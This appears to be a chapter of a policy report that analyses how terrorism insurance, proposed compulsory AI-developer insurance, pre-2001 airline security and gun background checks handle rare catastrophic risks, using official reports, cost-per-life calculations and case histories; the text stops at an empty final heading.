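Before the attacks, American commercial policies normally covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, and reinsurers reimbursed about two-thirds of it, according to the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Reinsurers then virtually stopped writing new terrorism cover, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *How CBO Analyzes Public-Private Risk Sharing in Insurance Markets*. This left ordinary insurers holding almost all the risk of a large attack, so they cut back cover and raised prices. Lenders often won't finance an uninsured building, so Congress feared that construction would stall.

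The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers, who may decline it. In return, the government bears part of the largest losses. The Treasury Secretary must first certify the attack as terrorism, which requires at least $5 million in insured losses. The government pays nothing unless certified attacks cost the industry more than $200 million in a year. Each insurer has a deductible equal to 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums in the types of insurance that the Act covers. The government pays 80 per cent of the insurer's losses above the deductible. Neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible has to pay for losses above $100 billion a year.

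An insurer with $5 billion in eligible premiums and $6 billion in claims from a certified attack would cover the first $1 billion itself and a fifth of the remaining $5 billion. It would pay $2 billion in total, and the Treasury the other $4 billion.

The government charges nothing for this in advance, but recovers money afterwards through a surcharge on commercial policies, including those of customers who declined terrorism cover. The Treasury must collect 140 per cent of the gap between what insurers paid and a benchmark for what the industry should bear. For 2026, the benchmark is $58.7 billion or the total insured loss, whichever is smaller. The table applies this rule to two imaginary attacks, with an assumed split of losses between insurers and government.

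| | $40 billion attack | $100 billion attack |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers pay | $25 billion | $45 billion |
| Treasury pays | $15 billion | $55 billion |
| Treasury must recover | $21 billion | $19 billion |
| Net result for the Treasury | $6 billion gain | $36 billion loss |

The Treasury can choose to recover more than the minimum. *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk and Its Effects on the Budget* (2020), a Congressional Budget Office working paper, estimated that the programme saves the government money on average, although the government bears the risk of a catastrophe. In effect, private insurers pay for the attacks they could probably survive, and taxpayers cover the rest up to the cap.

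The Act restored the market. About 60 to 80 per cent of eligible customers have terrorism cover, depending on the measure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026). But the programme has never paid a claim, because the Treasury has never certified an attack.

Congress meant the programme to last three years, while the industry built up the data and capital to manage alone. It has since extended the programme four times. Congress missed the renewal deadline at the end of 2014, and the programme lapsed for 12 days. *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from Senator Crapo's office, reports that exclusions insurers had filed in advance took effect automatically and that cover became effectively unavailable. The senator was arguing for renewal, but the exclusions suggest that insurers did not want to carry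 the risk alone, even after twelve years without a claim.

The programme is due to expire at the end of 2027. In June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it to 2034 and to raise the certification threshold to $10 million starting in 2029 (Roundtable Weekly, *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization*, 2026). The Senate passed its own extension to 2034 on 28 September. According to Hemenway's *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (2026), the two bills differed, so Congress still had to agree on one version.

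### The attacks that the cover leaves out

A nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack could kill far more people than a conventional bomb, yet American terrorism insurance covers it least. The programme would reimburse insurers for such an attack. But insurers needn't offer terrorism cover for anything the underlying policy excludes, and many policies exclude contamination of this kind whatever its cause. Reinsurance for these attacks is also scarce. The Federal Insurance Office found that insurers have begun to offer somewhat more of this cover voluntarily, though probably much less in big cities, where one attack would produce the most claims at once.

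Workers' compensation is the main exception. State laws require it to cover injuries and deaths at work and do not let insurers exclude terrorism or any type of weapon. The Act does not apply to life or health insurance. If someone released a pathogen that killed thousands of people at home, the programme would therefore not cover most of the deaths.

Britain had chosen a different arrangement after an IRA bomb wrecked the Baltic Exchange in the City of London in April 1992 and reinsurers stopped covering terrorism. In 1993 the government and the insurance industry set up Pool Re, a mutual reinsurer owned by its member insurers. Members pay premiums into a common fund, which covers losses from certified attacks once each member has borne a fixed share. If the fund runs out, the Treasury lends to Pool Re without limit, and Pool Re pays the Treasury a fee for that guarantee.

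Pool Re has paid more than £600 million in claims, mostly for the IRA bombs of the 1990s, without drawing on the government's guarantee. After September 2001 it extended its cover to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Insurers can therefore cover even these attacks if a government accepts the unlimited part of the loss. But Pool Re insures commercial property and lost business, so, like the American programme, it would do little for most families of those killed.

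### Exclusions for cyberattacks and AI

Cyber insurance allows a cleaner comparison of frequent and catastrophic losses than terrorism insurance does, because the same companies sell the same customers cover for both. Ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, surged from 2019. Insurers raised prices, required better security and narrowed their terms, and the Federal Insurance Office judged that the market had largely adapted by 2022. But insurers wrote exclusions for losses that could hit thousands of customers at once.

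The drug company Merck was one of many victims of NotPetya, malicious software that Western governments attributed to Russian military intelligence. Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies, and its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike acts. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck, partly because the insurers had left the old wording unchanged as cyberattacks by states became common. An appeals court agreed in May 2023 that the exclusion required military action. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was to hear the case.

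In August 2022, Lloyd's of London, the marketplace where many specialist insurers operate, told its members to change their standalone cyber policies. From 31 March 2023, new policies had to exclude losses from war and from any state-backed attack that significantly impairs a country's ability to function. Insurers can still cover a criminal gang's attack that shuts down a factory. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute in Washington, told the US Treasury that the terrorism programme was not designed for cyber risk and called for a separate federal reinsurance scheme (FDD, 2026).

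Insurers began to limit cover for AI before any disaster comparable to the September 2001 attacks. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a fault in one AI system that caused 10,000 losses at once. In January 2026, optional exclusions for generative AI took effect in the standard liability forms that the data company Verisk writes for American insurers. Specialist firms have begun to sell cover for AI tools that perform badly. As happened with cyber risk, insurers are covering ordinary failures but increasingly doubt whether they can cover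 failures that affect many customers at once.

### Does insurance prevent attacks?

Insurers have sometimes prevented disasters as well as paid for them. In 1866 engineers and businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, whose inspectors examined the boilers it covered. Boilers exploded often enough for the inspectors to learn the causes, and owners could repair cracked boilers.

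An insurer could offer a lower premium to the owner of an office tower who fits stronger glass or moves the car park, but in the United States the saving would be tiny. Terrorism cover has accounted for only 1 to 2 per cent of premiums in the eligible types of insurance, so a company that pays $100,000 a year for all of them pays perhaps $1,500 for terrorism cover. Halving that would save $750 a year, which would cover little of the cost of stronger glass.

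The federal programme weakens even this incentive. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk*, because the surcharge was spread over all commercial policyholders, a business that moved or improved its safety features did not get the full benefit in lower premiums. The office's director, Holtz-Eakin (2005), told the Senate that premiums closer to expected losses might speed up such changes. Julie Rochman of the American Insurance Association objected, in ThinkAdvisor's *TRIA Report Gives Little Attention to Group Life* (2005), that terrorism was too unusual for traditional loss-control techniques. Insurers also lack the information that Hartford's inspectors had. One of their trade groups complained to Hemenway that the government keeps data on attempted attacks secret.

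Better protection for one building can also make another more attractive to attackers. After an IRA bomb in Bishopsgate in 1993, police set up a ring of checkpoints around the City of London. In February 1996 the IRA bombed South Quay in Docklands, a newer financial district outside the ring. We can't know whether the checkpoints caused the change of target. The economists Darius Lakdawalla and George Zanjani argued in 2005 that such displacement can justify subsidised insurance. If owners protect themselves partly by shifting risk to their neighbours, a subsidy that makes them spend less on protection may do some good. The argument applies to guards and barriers that send an attacker elsewhere, but not to stronger glass that nobody notices from the street or ventilation that removes germs from the air.

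There is no good evidence that premiums or conditions of cover have made a catastrophic attack less likely, though attacks on that scale are so rare that there is little evidence against it either. The programmes have kept buildings financed and businesses open, which is valuable but leaves prevention to the police and intelligence services. Even the evidence from ransomware insurance is ambiguous, because an insurer's results improve when it charges more or covers less, whether or not its customers suffer fewer attacks.

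### Compulsory insurance for AI developers

Terrorism insurance covers potential victims, who can do little about an attacker's intentions. The proposed compulsory AI insurance would cover the developer, which can test a model, restrict it or delay its release. The weak record of terrorism insurance in preventing attacks therefore doesn't settle whether compulsory AI insurance would work. Nuclear power is a closer precedent. American law requires nuclear plant operators to carry private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, and limits their liability beyond that.

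In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil argued that a company that can go bankrupt has too little reason to prevent a loss larger than its assets. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and its developer could pay at most $100 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $100 million. Weil would have courts make up the $900 million difference by awarding punitive damages when the same carelessness causes a smaller accident that the developer can afford. If such an accident has a 1-in-10 chance of happening, the punitive damages would be $9 billion. Compulsory insurance would help ensure that the developer could pay, and would give the insurer a reason to inspect the model before release.

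But the insurer has no direct financial interest in losses above the policy limit. With a limit of $10 billion, it loses the same amount whether the disaster costs $20 billion or $1 trillion, and it has no past disasters on which to base a price. It would do best by reducing the moderate claims that arrive every year. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that insurers in general often find it easier to adjust prices and exclusions than to make their customers safer. Weil's punitive damages are meant to close this gap, but they depend on small accidents that share a cause with the catastrophe. Someone who uses a model to help make a pathogen may cause no accident or lawsuit until the pathogen is released.

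Liability insurance also pays only if the developer is liable. Surnow notes in *Who Pays?*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that American law has not settled whether AI providers are responsible for what others do with their models. Congress could settle that by statute. A requirement to insure would then have some effect even if insurers priced the risk badly, because a developer that no insurer would cover could not release its model. But insurers would then be acting as licensing authorities, with at most a few billion dollars of their own at stake in a decision that could cost many times as much.

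Governments could cover the risk that insurers refuse and charge developers for it in advance, as the researcher Cristian Trout proposed in 2024. Someone would still have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, but a government has more reason than an insurer to count the whole loss. The government would also have to keep charging through years without a claim. The Congressional Budget Office has discussed risk-based prices for federal terrorism cover since at least 2005, and Congress has extended the programme four times without introducing such prices.

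## Airline security before September 2001

Before September 2001, insurers covered terrorism at no extra charge, and many of the people responsible for American airline security had almost as little concern about hijacking. Nobody had hijacked or bombed an American airliner for more than ten years. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set the security rules, and the airlines carried them out, mostly through contractors who paid their screeners the minimum wage.

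The 9/11 Commission's *Staff Report* (2004) on aviation security describes six layers of defence. In theory, if one layer failed, another would stop the attacker. The 19 hijackers had to get past four of these layers: intelligence, passenger prescreening, the checkpoint and security on board. Officials had designed them in response to earlier attackers, most of whom wanted to live.

### Bombs in the hold

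The deadliest attacks on airliners in the 1980s were bombings. Bombs killed 329 people on an Air India flight in 1985, 115 on a Korean Air flight in 1987 and 270 in the attack on Pan Am 103 in 1988. The FAA worried most about bombers who would check in a bag and then leave the airport. Airlines therefore kept some bags off the aircraft until their owners had boarded, which would not stop a bomber who was willing to die.

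Airlines used a program called CAPPS to choose which bags received extra security measures. It gave each passenger a risk score and picked some people at random so that terrorists could not learn how to avoid selection. It selected up to 7 per cent of passengers. On 11 September it selected 10 of the 19 hijackers, including nine of the ten on the two American Airlines flights, according to the 9/11 Commission.

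Selection affected only checked luggage, which the airline either screened for explosives or held back until the passenger boarded. Waleed al Shehri, one of the ten hijackers selected, had not checked a bag, so his selection had no effect. The hijackers carried their knives and sprays in their pockets or hand luggage, which screeners treated like any other passenger's.

American airlines carried about 1.8 million passengers a day, so CAPPS could select up to 126,000 of them. Even on the day of the attacks, only about one alert in 12,600 would have picked out a hijacker. That ratio is tolerable if an alert only leads a screener to open a bag, but it would be unworkable if every alert led to a police inquiry. From August 1996, when staff still did the prescreening manually, airlines had to search or test selected passengers' hand luggage. The FAA dropped that requirement when it automated the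 system the following year.

CAPPS fits poorly with the argument that rare attacks cannot be detected. Its designers had few recent American hijackings to learn from, yet it selected 10 of the 19 hijackers (53 per cent) and at most 7 per cent of passengers in general. Ten cases are a small sample, and one of them, the group's leader Mohamed Atta, was selected at random. The score probably still helped to distinguish the hijackers from other passengers, but the airlines used it only to look for bombs in checked bags.

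The *Staff Report* attributes the narrower rule to worries about delays, annoyed customers and accusations of discrimination. One of the system's designers told the Commission that policymakers also feared screeners would concentrate on the selected passengers and neglect everyone else. Officials thought the checkpoint was working well enough without extra searches. Flynn (2004), who ran FAA security from 1993 to 2000, pointed out in *Statement of Cathal L. Flynn to the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks* that the checkpoint already screened everybody, so there was no need to select anyone there.

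The FAA also had a list of people whom airlines had to refuse to carry. It contained 12 names, while TIPOFF, the State Department's terrorist watchlist, had about 60,000. Two of the hijackers, on whom the government already had leads, were on TIPOFF but not on the FAA's list. Flynn testified that he did not know TIPOFF existed until the Commission's hearings in January 2004. To use the full watchlist, the FAA would have needed intelligence agencies to clear each name separately. The FAA had access to an older version, but most entries lacked a date of birth, so airlines could not have told a suspect from an innocent person with the same name.

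### Four-inch blades

Checkpoints defended against an older kind of attack. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, many hijackers wanted to be flown to Cuba, and others wanted political concessions. They needed a weapon to threaten the crew, so the FAA required airlines to look for guns and large knives. Screeners set the metal detectors to respond to the amount of metal in a .22-calibre gun or more.

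The rules banned blades of 4 inches or more. The airlines' guide for screeners allowed shorter ones unless they looked menacing. The guide barred box cutters from the cabin but did not explain how to tell one from a pocket knife. In 1993 the FAA rejected a proposal to ban all knives, partly because the more sensitive detectors needed to find small ones would have caused many more false alarms and longer queues. The FAA did not test whether screeners could find short knives. In 2000 the main checkpoint for American Airlines Flight 11 reported confiscating 13 guns, 8 grenades and no knives.

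Nawaf al Hazmi set off two metal detectors in a row at Dulles airport, near Washington. A screener checked him with a hand-held detector and let him through, although video shows an unidentified object clipped to his back pocket, according to the 9/11 Commission. If the object was a short knife, the screener would probably have returned it even after finding it.

The checkpoints may still have limited the attackers' choice of weapons. By most accounts the hijackers had no guns, and Flynn inferred that they thought guns were too likely to be detected. If he was right, a defence against ordinary hijackers also forced mass murderers to use weaker weapons. Short knives were enough on 11 September because of how airlines had trained their crews.

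Government auditors reported in April 2000 that checkpoint screeners were missing dangerous objects, and a study for the FAA found that detection had worsened between 1999 and 2000. These findings were better evidence about the checkpoints than the lack of hijackings, but many officials and airline managers took that lack as proof that the system worked. One airline's security director described this approach as "if it ain't broke, don't fix it".

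A decade without an attack is weak evidence of safety, because even if attacks happen independently and once a decade on average, the chance of a decade without one is e^−1, or about 37 per cent. Inspectors can test screening without waiting for an attack by hiding a test weapon in a bag, which partly overcomes the shortage of cases that Jonas and Harper thought made data mining unworkable. The FAA ran such tests regularly and got bad results, but by September 2001 it had not finished the new rules for the companies that did the screening, which Congress had ordered in 1996.

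### Cooperating with hijackers

Airlines told their crews to cooperate with hijackers who got on board with weapons. The FAA had developed this doctrine, the Common Strategy, with the industry and the FBI in the early 1980s. Crews learned not to try to overpower hijackers, to land as soon as possible and to play for time. The FAA believed that the longer a hijacking lasted, the more likely it was to end peacefully. One airline included in its training material a news report about a man with a knife who broke into a cockpit because he wanted to fly the plane. He killed the pilot before the co-pilot overpowered him. The airline acknowledged that resistance had worked in this case but reminded crews not to try to overpower hijackers.

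Cockpit doors were supposed to stay locked during flight, but a strong person could force one open. The same key opened the cockpit door on every Boeing 757 and 767, and every American Airlines flight attendant carried one. Better doors would have helped little while crews were expected to cooperate with hijackers. In early 2001, the chairman of the pilots' union security committee said he would open even a vault door if hijackers had a noose around a flight attendant's neck.

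There were only 33 federal air marshals, and none flew on domestic routes. The Defense Department and the FBI had tried to end the programme in the early 1990s because armed marshals might interfere with a hostage rescue.

Aircraft engineers use backup systems to make catastrophic failures extremely unlikely, and the FAA hoped layers of security would work similarly. Four layers that each miss one attacker in five would together miss one in 625 if their failures were independent. But a hijacker with a short knife who was willing to die could get past all of the layers for related reasons. Bag matching did not affect him, the checkpoint allowed his weapon, and the crew expected him to make demands and land. Taipale's staged screening had the same weakness.

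### What the warnings could justify

In December 1994 four members of an Algerian armed group seized Air France Flight 8969 in Algiers. French officials received intelligence that the hijackers meant to destroy the plane over Paris. When the plane stopped in Marseille, the hijackers demanded 27 tonnes of fuel, about three times what they needed to reach Paris. French commandos stormed the plane and killed all four. The hijackers had murdered three passengers, but the other passengers and the crew survived. An official could have concluded that some hijackers were now willing to die, or that delay and a rescue worked even against such hijackers.

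Early the next year, investigators in Manila uncovered a plan to blow up 12 American airliners over the Pacific. Its leader, Ramzi Yousef, had organised the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center. His accomplice Abdul Hakim Murad told the Philippine authorities that he and Yousef had also discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. The bomb plot was much further advanced, and it reinforced the FAA's view that bombs were the main danger.

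The FAA's analysts considered suicide hijacking. In 1999 they judged that al Qaeda would use it only as a last resort, because it offered no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. In a spring 2001 presentation, the agency told airlines and airports that suicide hijacking was possible but that no group seemed to be thinking of it. By then its intelligence unit was receiving nearly 200 pieces of threat information a day. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism adviser, testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens or hundreds of thousands of warnings.

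Before the September 2001 attacks, al Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans. *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report, quotes a note that Clarke wrote a week before the attacks. He complained that one school of thought implicitly treated al Qaeda as a nuisance that killed a score of Americans every 18 to 24 months. Clarke thought this was badly wrong, but even he asked his colleagues to imagine hundreds of deaths rather than thousands. Losses from terrorism are heavy-tailed, so past attacks gave little idea of how bad the next could be.

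Officials could not have acted on every warning, but they could have made several useful changes without believing any particular one. The Commission argued that a serious review of suicide hijacking could have suggested searching the passengers whom CAPPS selected, expanding the no-fly list, hardening cockpit doors and preparing crews for a different kind of hijacking. Searching selected passengers would have helped against any hijacker, and airlines had recently done part of it. Dropping those searches was a mistake even on what officials knew at the time, because the test results were poor.

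The Common Strategy is harder to fault. According to the FAA, people trying to escape conditions at home carried out most international hijackings in the 1990s, and they rarely hurt anyone. Crews that fought every hijacker would probably have caused deaths that cooperation would have avoided. A former FAA tester told the Commission that security staff should stop a hijacker first and worry about his motives later. That is right at a checkpoint, but on board a plane the hijacker's motives determine whether cooperation saves lives. The FAA could at least have told crews that some hijackers might want to die, but its training gave no guidance on how to deal with them.

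The Commission also faulted the intelligence agencies for not using the methods they had developed after Pearl Harbor to prevent surprise attacks. Analysts were supposed to imagine an attack, work out what signs would precede it and look for those signs. The Commission believed that an analyst who imagined a suicide hijacking from the enemy's side would soon have seen that it required a pilot willing to die, and that flight training was therefore a sign to watch for. This is easier to see in hindsight, because the same exercise could have produced hundreds of other plots. Still, relatively few people learn to fly large jets, so this sign would have been easier to follow up than most.

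### United 93

Passengers on the first hijacked planes had good reason to think that cooperating would save them. A hijacker on Flight 11 told them that the plane was returning to the airport. Some people on United Airlines Flight 175 began to suspect that the hijackers meant to crash the plane, and one told someone on the ground by phone that passengers were thinking of storming the cockpit. But they had little time, and nobody had yet seen a hijacked plane used in this way.

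Hijackers seized United 93 at 9:28 on the morning of 11 September 2001, after planes had hit the World Trade Center at 8:46 and 9:03. Passengers and crew phoned people on the ground, learned what had happened and decided to fight. They attacked at 9:57, less than an hour after the second impact. The hijackers, who were flying towards Washington, crashed the plane into a field in Pennsylvania at 10:03, killing all 40 passengers and crew but nobody on the ground.

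The government adapted more slowly. According to the *Staff Report*, the air defence centre for the north-eastern United States did not receive authority to shoot down hijacked planes until 10:31. Its commanders were unsure how the fighter pilots over New York and Washington should act on the order, so they did not pass it on.

Passengers have continued to resist since then. In December 2001 passengers and crew overpowered a man trying to set off a bomb in his shoe on a flight from Paris to Miami. In 2003 passengers and crew on an Australian airliner stopped a man with wooden stakes who was trying to enter the cockpit. Knowing that a hijacker might intend to kill them all was enough for passengers to abandon the old doctrine without training or equipment.

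### Doors and air marshals

The FAA gave airlines until April 2003 to fit stronger cockpit doors to more than 6,000 planes, at $30,000 to $50,000 each. The government also expanded the air marshal service from 33 people to several thousand. In 2008 the engineer Mark Stewart and the political scientist John Mueller compared the two measures. Stewart and Mueller, in *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, divided each one's annual cost by the number of lives it could be expected to save:

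cost per life saved = annual cost / (expected deaths a year × share of risk removed)

They assumed that without the new measures, an attack like that of September 2001 would happen once every ten years, killing an average of 300 people a year. Better security before boarding would remove half of the risk. Doors, resistance by passengers and crew, and air marshals would each remove a sixth if marshals were on every flight. They put the chance of marshals being on a hijacked plane at 10 per cent, so they credited marshals with a tenth of that sixth. The last row of the table shows the results of their method for other attack rates, using $10 million per life, the top of the range that American regulators usually accept.

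| | Hardened doors | Air marshals |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost | $40 million | $900 million |
| Share of risk removed | 16.67 per cent | 1.67 per cent |
| Expected lives saved a year | 50 | 5 |
| Cost per life saved | $800,000 | $180 million |
| Attack rate needed for $10 million per life | One in 125 years | 1.8 a year |

The equal shares are little more than a guess, but the gap between the two measures is so large that the guess matters little. Doors would still cost less than $10 million per life saved if they removed only 1.33 per cent of the risk, while marshals would have to remove 30 per cent to meet the same threshold. On these figures, an official in 2000 who estimated a 1 per cent annual chance of such an attack already had reason to install the doors, provided that crews would keep them shut.

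Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, added economic losses and put the total cost of a successful attack with one plane at about $50 billion. Marshals, who by then cost $1.2 billion a year, would be worth the money only if more than two attacks a year would otherwise succeed. The calculation assumes that the layers of security are independent, which Stewart and Mueller acknowledge may not hold, and which was not true in 2001. If every other layer failed together, marshals on a tenth of flights would prevent a tenth of attacks, and would pay for themselves if there was an attack about every four years. That threshold is much lower, but it is still far more attacks than the United States has experienced. The calculation also leaves out attacks that marshals deter.

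A strong cockpit door can also protect an attacker who is already behind it. Stewart and Mueller warned that hijackers might rush the cockpit when a pilot opened the door during a flight, and that the door would then protect them. In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight locked out the captain, the person most likely to have saved the passengers, and flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

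### After a larger first attack

American airline security adapted quickly after the first planes hit, but the attacks still killed nearly 3,000 people and, by Stewart and Mueller's upper estimate, cost about $200 billion. The passengers of United 93 could act on what had happened to the earlier flights because the attack came in stages, television coverage made the method obvious and they had phones. If the hijackers had seized and crashed all four planes at the same moment, nobody on board could have learned from the other flights.

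Learning from an attack can reduce harm only from later attacks. Suppose it prevents 90 per cent of that later harm. If criminals would otherwise use a new card-fraud trick a thousand times, learning from the first theft prevents almost 90 per cent of the total loss. But if a group's first attack does nine-tenths of all the harm the group would ever do, learning from it prevents only 9 per cent of the total.

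A deliberate release of a pathogen could fall anywhere between these two cases. People can change their behaviour during an epidemic, as the passengers of United 93 did during the attacks. But they can't see the first infections happen, and how many people could still be protected would depend on how many were already infected when doctors recognised the disease.

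## Background checks on gun buyers

American gun dealers have to check whether a customer is allowed to own a gun, whereas airport screeners looked for weapons that passengers were not allowed to carry. Dealers use the National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS), which the FBI has run since 1998. It relies almost entirely on records of what people have already done.

The main purpose of a background check is to keep guns from ordinary criminals, but the same check applies to a buyer who plans to kill as many strangers as possible. Mass public shootings kill far fewer people than the attacks of September 2001 did, but they happen often enough to show what kind of person gets past such a check.

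### How a check works

The customer shows photo identification and fills in a form, and the dealer sends the details to the FBI or, in some states, to a state agency. Software then compares these details with three databases, according to Giffords, a group that campaigns for gun control. One lists people arrested for or charged with serious crimes. Another includes arrest warrants and domestic violence protection orders. The third holds disqualifying records that don't fit in the other two, such as most mental health records. In 2015, checks made through call centres took just over two minutes on average.

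Federal law bars ten categories of people from buying guns (Department of Justice, 2025). They are people convicted of a felony, people under indictment, fugitives, users of illegal drugs, some people with a history of mental illness, people in the country illegally, people dishonourably discharged from the military, people who have renounced their citizenship, people under a domestic violence restraining order, and people convicted of a domestic violence misdemeanour.

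If no record matches, the sale goes ahead. If a record matches, an examiner checks whether it belongs to the buyer and whether it disqualifies him. A common difficulty is an arrest with no recorded outcome. If the dealer has heard nothing after three business days, federal law allows the sale, although some states make the buyer wait longer. The FBI keeps working on the case for a while. If it then finds that the buyer was disqualified, it tells the federal firearms agency, the ATF, which may have to retrieve the gun. According to the FBI's *National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS) Denials Report* (2024), 3,139 denials in 2023 potentially required the ATF to retrieve a gun.

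Federal law does not require private sellers to run a check, though some states do. In a survey published in 2017, 22 per cent of gun owners had got their latest gun without a check.

The system ran 25.05 million checks in 2025, down from 26.8 million in 2024, according to Beautiful Public Data's *U.S. Firearm Background Checks Declined for Fifth Straight Year in 2025*. The total includes checks that states run to issue and recheck gun permits, as well as checks for sales. Figures from the gun industry's trade association, which SGB Media published, imply that permit checks made up about 29 per cent of the total in December 2025.

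The FBI denied 116,587 purchases in 2023 and, according to Giffords, more than 110,000 in 2024. These figures leave out denials by state agencies, so dividing them by the number of all checks would make denials look rarer than they are. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Background Checks for Firearm Transfers, 2021* (2025) includes both FBI and state denials. Federal, state and local agencies received about 22.4 million applications in 2021 and denied about 371,000, or 1.7 per cent.

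Some denials are false alarms. In 2023 the FBI received 22,615 challenges from people it had refused, and by the end of the year it had overturned 6,263 denials, equal to about 5 per cent of those it issued that year. The most common reason was that fingerprints showed the record belonged to someone else. The true error rate may be higher, since not everyone appeals. However, a wrongly refused buyer suffers much less than an innocent person whom the police investigate for terrorism.

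The three-day rule spares lawful buyers a longer wait when a check is slow, but it also lets some disqualified buyers get guns. In 2017 the FBI had not finished 310,232 checks after three business days, and it later referred 6,004 of those cases, about one in 52, to the ATF to retrieve a gun. Nobody knows how many of the other buyers were disqualified, because the FBI deletes checks that it never resolves. NRA-ILA (2019), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, suggested that this other 98.1 per cent might all have been lawful buyers. Even if one in 25 of all the buyers with unfinished checks were disqualified, a longer wait would delay 24 lawful buyers for each disqualified one.

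### How mass shooters got their guns

The best-known figures come from the Violence Project, a database built by Jillian Peterson and James Densley with funding from the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency. It covers 172 people who carried out public shootings that killed four or more people between 1966 and 2019. The institute's *Public Mass Shootings* (2022) reports that 77 per cent of them bought at least some of their guns legally and 13 per cent bought guns illegally. More than 80 per cent of those who attacked schools stole guns from family members, so any background check would have screened the relative rather than the attacker.

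The 77 per cent figure covers only cases where the researchers could establish how the attacker got his guns, and in 32.5 per cent of cases they could not. That leaves about 116 known cases, of which about 89 involved a legal purchase. Depending on the unknown cases, the share for all 172 attackers could be from 52 to 84 per cent. The database also begins long before dealers had to run checks, so some early purchases were legal only because buyers faced few legal requirements at the time.

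Other counts give similar results. Melgar and Dunn (2020), using a list compiled by the magazine *Mother Jones*, found that 74 per cent of mass shooters since 1982 had obtained their guns legally. Axios' *Many mass shooters acquire guns legally* (2023) reported that the suspects in the 2023 shootings in Nashville and Louisville had both bought their guns legally.

Everytown for Gun Safety, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, found in *Twelve Years of Mass Shootings in the United States* that one in four mass shootings between 2009 and 2020 involved a shooter whom the law already barred from having a gun. It uses a wider definition of a mass shooting, and most of the attacks it counts took place entirely in private, often within families. If the share is similar for public attacks, perfect enforcement of the existing rules could have affected at most about a quarter of them.

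### Three attackers who bought from dealers

On 1 October 2017 a 64-year-old man fired more than 1,000 rounds from a hotel in Las Vegas into the crowd at a concert. He killed 58 people that night, and two more later died of their wounds. He had bought more than 50 guns, mostly rifles, in the previous year and passed the background checks because nothing in his past disqualified him. The FBI could not identify a clear motive.

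Faster examiners and more complete databases would have made no difference in his case. Federal law also requires the government to destroy the record of a successful check within 24 hours, so whoever handled his fiftieth purchase could not have seen the other 49. Dealers must report a customer who buys several handguns within a few days, but in most states this doesn't apply to rifles. If Congress changed both rules, an examiner might notice someone buying a rifle a week. But most people who buy many guns are collectors, and the examiner would still need a legal reason to refuse a sale.

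The base-rate problem also makes it hard to predict which buyers will become mass shooters. In 2018, the worst year in the Violence Project's data, there were nine attacks. If each attacker had applied to buy one gun that year, they would have made nine of the 22.4 million applications. Schneier's imaginary detector, which wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless cases, would have flagged about 25,000 innocent applications for every attacker.

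The other two cases were administrative failures. On 5 November 2017 Devin Kelley killed 26 people at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas. The Air Force had convicted him of domestic violence in 2012, which barred him from buying a gun, but it never sent his fingerprints or the outcome of the case to the FBI. The Defense Department's inspector general counted six missed opportunities to notify law enforcement and found "no valid reason" for the failures, according to Axios' *Report shows Air Force failed to flag Texas church shooter to FBI* (2018).

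Congress responded in March 2018 with the Fix NICS Act, which requires federal agencies to certify twice a year that they are submitting their records. The Defense Department did not certify compliance in any of the three periods from January 2022 to June 2023. It told the Department of Justice that it had made sweeping progress but could not rule out small discrepancies. In each period it reported submitting slightly more records than it had counted, which suggests that miscounting is part of the remaining problem.

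State records are harder to fix because the federal government cannot force states to hand them over. In a 2020 survey that Giffords cites, only 23 states said that at least 80 per cent of the felony charges in their databases had a recorded outcome.

Dylann Roof tried to buy a pistol on 11 April 2015. An FBI examiner saw that police had recently arrested him on a drug charge. He had admitted possessing the drug. That admission should have disqualified him, but it was in a police report that the examiner never obtained, partly because an error in the records sent her to the wrong agency. The check was still unfinished after three business days, so the dealer was free to sell him the pistol, and did. On 17 June he used it to kill nine people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina. The FBI's director said afterwards that Roof should not have been able to buy the pistol.

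Roof attacked more than two months after his attempt to buy the gun, so even a correct answer several weeks late would have given the ATF a chance to take it back. The Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control* describes a 2019 bill that would have extended the three business days to several weeks, and Congress.wiki's *Enhanced Background Checks Act of 2025* describes a similar bill introduced in June 2025. Congress has so far lengthened the period only for buyers under 21. It did so in 2022, after an 18-year-old with a legally bought rifle killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Examiners who find a possible problem in such a buyer's record now have up to ten business days to resolve it.

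### The limits of a person's record

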